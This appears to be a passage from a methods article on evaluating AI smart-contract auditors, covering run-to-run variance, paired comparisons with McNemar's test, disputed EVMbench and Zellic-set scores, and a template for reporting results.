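An AI auditor can also give different results on the same code. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

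*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found even more variation on four tasks, including estimating redshifts in astronomy. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. The 46.1% also measures how reliably a single run distinguishes the configurations, where 100% is perfect. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, averaging three runs would raise this to about 72%, and ten runs to about 90%.

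Repeated runs reduce only one part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the two parts:

variance of recall = (variance between bugs + variance between runs / K) / n

Here K is the number of runs and n is the number of bugs. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never answers correctly to questions it always does. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. If the same held for the score of 57 out of 120, four runs would reduce the standard error from 4.6 percentage points to about 3.2, and unlimited runs would reduce it to about 2.6. Reducing it further would require more bugs, preferably from more projects.

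Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, does not remove the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still measured a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points at a temperature of zero. Miller warns that a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repetition cannot remove.

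Evaluators should decide on the number of runs in advance and average all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. If 150 versions of an AI auditor all had a true recall of 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, the highest score among them would typically be about 81%.

0xfirefist developed a Solidity auditor over more than 150 runs and tested it on the DODO contest, where it found 14 of the 17 bugs (82.4%). The best human participant found eight. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 94%, even before allowing for any selection among runs. All 17 bugs come from one project, so the interval is weak evidence of how the auditor would perform on others.

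### Comparing two systems on the same bugs

Two AI auditors tested on the same bugs should be compared bug by bug. The bugs that only one of them found are the useful ones, because bugs that both found or both missed usually don't show which auditor is better.

The two best configurations in Peng and colleagues' test found 57 and 45 of the 120 bugs. The same totals can arise in different ways:

| | Similar strengths | Different strengths |
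|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 37 | 27 |
| Only the first system found it | 20 | 30 |
| Only the second system found it | 8 | 18 |
| Neither found it | 55 | 45 |
| Difference in recall (95% range) | 10 points (1.5 to 18.5) | 10 points (−1 to 21) |
| p-value | about 0.04 | about 0.11 |

The p-value comes from McNemar's test. If the two systems were equally good, each bug found by only one of them would be equally likely to be either system's, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 occurs in about 4% of series of 28 tosses, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 18 occurs in about 11% of series of 48. At the usual 5% threshold, the difference between the systems is significant in the left column but not in the right.

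The published totals alone are not enough to tell whether the difference is statistically significant. If the second system found nothing that the first missed, the bugs found by only one system would split 12 to 0, and p would be about 0.0005. If the systems had no bugs in common, the split would be 57 to 45 and p about 0.28. Peng and colleagues released their scripts and data, so others may be able to recover the actual split.

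McNemar's test also assumes that bugs are independent. To allow for related bugs within a repository, evaluators can repeatedly choose repositories at random, swap the two systems' results for every bug in them, and recalculate the difference in detection rates. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Comparing two systems bug by bug usually gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate scores, because AI auditors tend to agree on which bugs are easy. Even so, EVMbench is small. If a quarter of the bugs are found by only one of the two systems, an evaluator needs about 190 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, and about 780 for a difference of 5 points. Leaderboards also compare many pairs of systems, so some differences will appear by chance. Peng and colleagues' 26 configurations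 form 325 pairs, and if all the configurations were equally good, about 16 pairs would still differ at the 5% level.

### Published scores on EVMbench

EVMbench reported 45.6% for the best configuration at launch, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Peng and colleagues reached 47.5%, and Nethermind reported 67%. Dria's *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench* gives 64.2% for the company's own AI auditor, Kai. Cecuro reports 91.45%.

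| | EVMbench's authors | Re-evaluation | AuditAgent | Kai | Cecuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45.6% | 47.5% | 67% | 64.2% | 91.45% |
| Bugs found | About 55 of 120 | 57 of 120 | About 80 of 120 | 77 of 120 | Fits 107 of 117 |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Own pipeline with a validation step | Own pipeline with a verifier | Own multi-agent system |
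| Runs | Probably several | One for most configurations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Matcher | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | EVMbench's or its own | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reports filed | Not part of the score | Not part of the score | 798 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who ran it | OpenAI, Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec | Researchers at Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec | Its developer | Its developer | Its developer |

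The 45.6% and 47.5% detection rates were obtained with the same model, scaffold and matcher. They differ by about two bugs out of 120, a gap that chance easily explains. The authors' 45.6% is probably an average, because no whole number of bugs out of 120 gives that rate. Three runs with 164 detections in total would produce it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the lead of AuditAgent and Kai. Nethermind's AuditAgent found about 23 more bugs than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the re-evaluation. A lenient matcher is also unlikely to explain the whole lead, because it would have had to accept wrong reports for about 23 of the 63 bugs that Claude missed. GPT-5 accepted only 2.5% of wrong reports in Peng and colleagues' test. The developers' pipelines probably did find more bugs, as a specialised scaffold can. But Nethermind describes two matchers without saying which one produced the 67%, and neither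 company says how many runs it used, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from better analysis and how much from extra attempts or additional reports.

#### The missing three bugs

Cecuro's score is consistent with finding 107 of 117 bugs, the total given on OpenAI's current announcement page. On the original list of 120, the score would be between 89% (107/120) and 92% (110/120), depending on how many of the other three bugs the system found. The difference in denominators therefore explains at most about two percentage points of the gap between Cecuro and Nethermind.

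OpenAI seems to have recalculated its own results after shortening the EVMbench list. The best exploit score was 72.2% at launch, according to Peng and colleagues, and is 71.0% on the current page. A benchmark needs version numbers because two studies can both report using EVMbench but have tested different lists.

An earlier Cecuro result is harder to interpret. Catenaa's *AI Audit Benchmark Shows Major Gap in Smart Contract Security* reports that the system identified 87.7% of the bugs, but also that it detected 101 of 120, which is 84.2%. No whole number out of 117 or 120 gives 87.7%. The 87.7% figure could be a per-project average, which is often higher than the pooled rate, an average over several runs, or a mistake.

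Cecuro's latest score is possible, since GPT-5.5 reached 80.8% when it had folders of auditing instructions, and most of the contest reports were public before recent models finished training. But we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap of more than 20 points between Cecuro and Nethermind comes from better models, memorisation, repeated runs, longer reports or easier matching. Errors in the ground truth also matter more when scores are this high. OpenZeppelin considers four of the original 120 entries invalid, so up to four of Cecuro's ten misses may not be real bugs.

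#### Baselines that disagree

Studies can be linked if they all test one common configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be a good link, because its published scores on EVMbench all lie between 45.6% and 47.5%. The GPT models are not:

| | Company's comparison | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% (Nethermind) | 24% to 28% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.2% (Dria) | 22% to 29% |

The gap for GPT-5.3-Codex is at least 12 bugs, which is larger than the usual difference between repeated runs of one configuration. Timeouts don't explain it, because every GPT configuration in the re-evaluation completed all 40 tasks. Peng and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, and they cite research in which some third-party services performed up to 47% differently from the official ones. They could not rule out such a problem. Different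 settings or model updates could also explain the gap.

Studies can be compared through a common configuration only if each team reruns it under its own conditions. The 20-point lead is a fair comparison of AuditAgent's and Claude Opus 4.6's recall if Nethermind graded both with the same matcher. If Nethermind copied Claude's score from elsewhere, the lead also reflects any difference between the matchers.

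Dria also reports that Kai's findings were worth $74,707 in contest rewards. One rounding bug in the Wildcat project accounts for $20,252 of this, or 27%. Without that bug, Kai's recall would fall by less than one percentage point, but its rewards would fall by more than a quarter. Evaluators who publish reward totals should therefore list the value of each bug and the total rewards available.

### Wake Arena and V12 on the Zellic set

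Wake Arena 3.1 found 63 of the 94 bugs in the Zellic set, and V12 found 41. Unlike the companies that published only totals for EVMbench, Ackee and Zellic both identify the contest findings that their systems detected. Comparing the two lists gives:

- 36 bugs that both found
- 27 that only Wake Arena found
- 5 that only V12 found
- 26 that neither found

McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which overstates the evidence because ten of Wake Arena's 27 extra bugs are in one project, Lend. Compared project by project, Wake Arena found more bugs than V12 in seven projects and the same number in the other seven. If the systems were equally good, one or the other would find more bugs in all seven untied projects about 1.6% of the time, so the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

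The size of the lead depends on the average:

| | Wake Arena 3.1 | V12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 67% | 44% | 23 points |
| Per-project recall | 73% | 57% | 16 points |
| Pooled recall without Lend | 65% | 47% | 18 points |

Applying Miller's formula for related questions to the pooled results gives a 95% range of about 14 to 33 points for the difference. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of bugs would widen the range to 6 to 41 points. Both ranges are probably somewhat too narrow because there are only 14 projects.

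Much of Wake Arena 3.1's lead over V12 could come from six months of progress in the underlying models, so the lead isn't a reliable measure of how much Ackee's design helps. Zellic published V12's results in September 2025, and Ackee tested Wake Arena 3.1 in March 2026. Ackee's figures for V12 match Zellic's in every project, so Ackee most likely copied them instead of running V12 again. Wake Arena 3.0, which Ackee tested in November 2025, found 43 bugs, only two more than V12. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort found 41 without a specialised system.

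The companies also disagree about the denominator. Zellic reports that V12 found two of two high-severity bugs in the project Lambo.win, while Ackee counts four in total. Zellic labels the two bugs H-01 and H-03, so the contest must have had at least three. Zellic's figures across all projects add up to 41 of 92, or 45%, but counting four bugs for Lambo.win makes the result 41 of 94, or 44%.

#### Matches that a stricter reader might reject

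Zellic prints many of V12's reports next to the contest findings, so readers can judge the matches. Some matches are generous, such as one for a finding in the Notional Exponent contest about a 16-bit counter. Once the counter reaches 65,535, the next increase reverts and nobody can start a withdrawal. V12 reported instead that the counter would grow past its limit and give two requests the same identifier. Zellic counted the finding as found because V12 named the right variable, although the failure it predicted cannot happen.

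Finding H-01 in the Phi contest is that `signatureClaim`, a function for claiming rewards, doesn't check which blockchain a signature was meant for. Both companies claimed to have found this bug based on a report about another function, which checks signatures for creating art. EVMbench's matcher requires a report to describe the same code path as the finding, so it would probably have rejected both claims.

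A mistake that favours both systems equally raises both detection rates but doesn't affect the comparison between them. The comparison is fairly robust. If a stricter matcher rejected ten of the 27 bugs that only Wake Arena found and none of the five that only V12 found, the split would be 17 to 5, with p of about 0.02 before allowing for related bugs.

Zellic's lists leave out V12's reports that matched no finding. Ackee links to Wake Arena's full reports, so an outsider could count the unmatched items in them and calculate Wake Arena's lowest possible precision.

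### A reporting template

A study should disclose the following:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | Dataset version, code commits, numbers of projects and bugs at each severity, and every entry removed, with the reason |
| AI auditor | Model and scaffold versions, prompts, reasoning effort, tools, web access and the service used to reach the model |
| Dates | Contest dates, the model's training cutoff and the date of the test |
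| Runs | Number planned and completed, timeouts, time limit, tokens and cost |
| Development | Number of versions tried, and whether any of them saw the test projects |
| Matcher | Model and instructions, treatment of partial matches and bundled reports, and the results of a human check |
| Reports | Number before and after merging, number matched, and how reviewers chose and judged the rest |
| People | Who ran the test, who judged the reports and what each of them sells |

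A company can make its own test more credible by handing over the judging, as Sherlock did in its comparison with ChatGPT and Claude.

The main results should include:

- pooled and per-project recall for each severity, averaged over all runs, with ranges from resampling whole projects
- the recall of all runs combined, if the evaluator wants to show it, with the number of runs
- matched reports as a share of all reports, and the number of further reports that reviewers confirmed or rejected
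- for any two systems, the numbers of bugs found by both, by each one alone and by neither, with a range for the difference in recall

A short version for the re-evaluation's best result would read: "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code found 57 of 120 high-severity bugs in 40 repositories (47.5%, 95% range about 36% to 59%) in one run, with GPT-5 as the matcher." The range assumes a correlation of 0.3 within repositories. A resampled range should replace it when the results for each bug are available.

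The most useful thing to publish is a table of outcomes for every bug. In the Lambo.win project, Wake Arena and V12 between them produced all four possible results:

| Project | Finding | Severity | Wake Arena 3.1, run 1 | V12, run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambo.win | H-01 | High | Found | Found |
| Lambo.win | H-02 | High | Found | Missed |
| Lambo.win | H-03 | High | Missed | Found |
| Lambo.win | H-04 | High | Missed | Missed |

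Each further run should have its own column, with entries that distinguish exact matches, partial matches, misses and unfinished runs. A companion table should list every report with its system, run, project, severity label, matched finding and the reviewer's verdict. Anyone can then recalculate recall and precision under different rules. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that works from a table of individual items and handles paired comparisons and related questions.

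Evaluators who test on confidential code can replace project and bug names with IDs in the published results table, as long as the IDs stay the same for every system. Outsiders couldn't check the matches, but they could still repeat the statistics. If a ground-truth entry later proves invalid, readers can delete its row and recalculate every score without rerunning the AI auditors.
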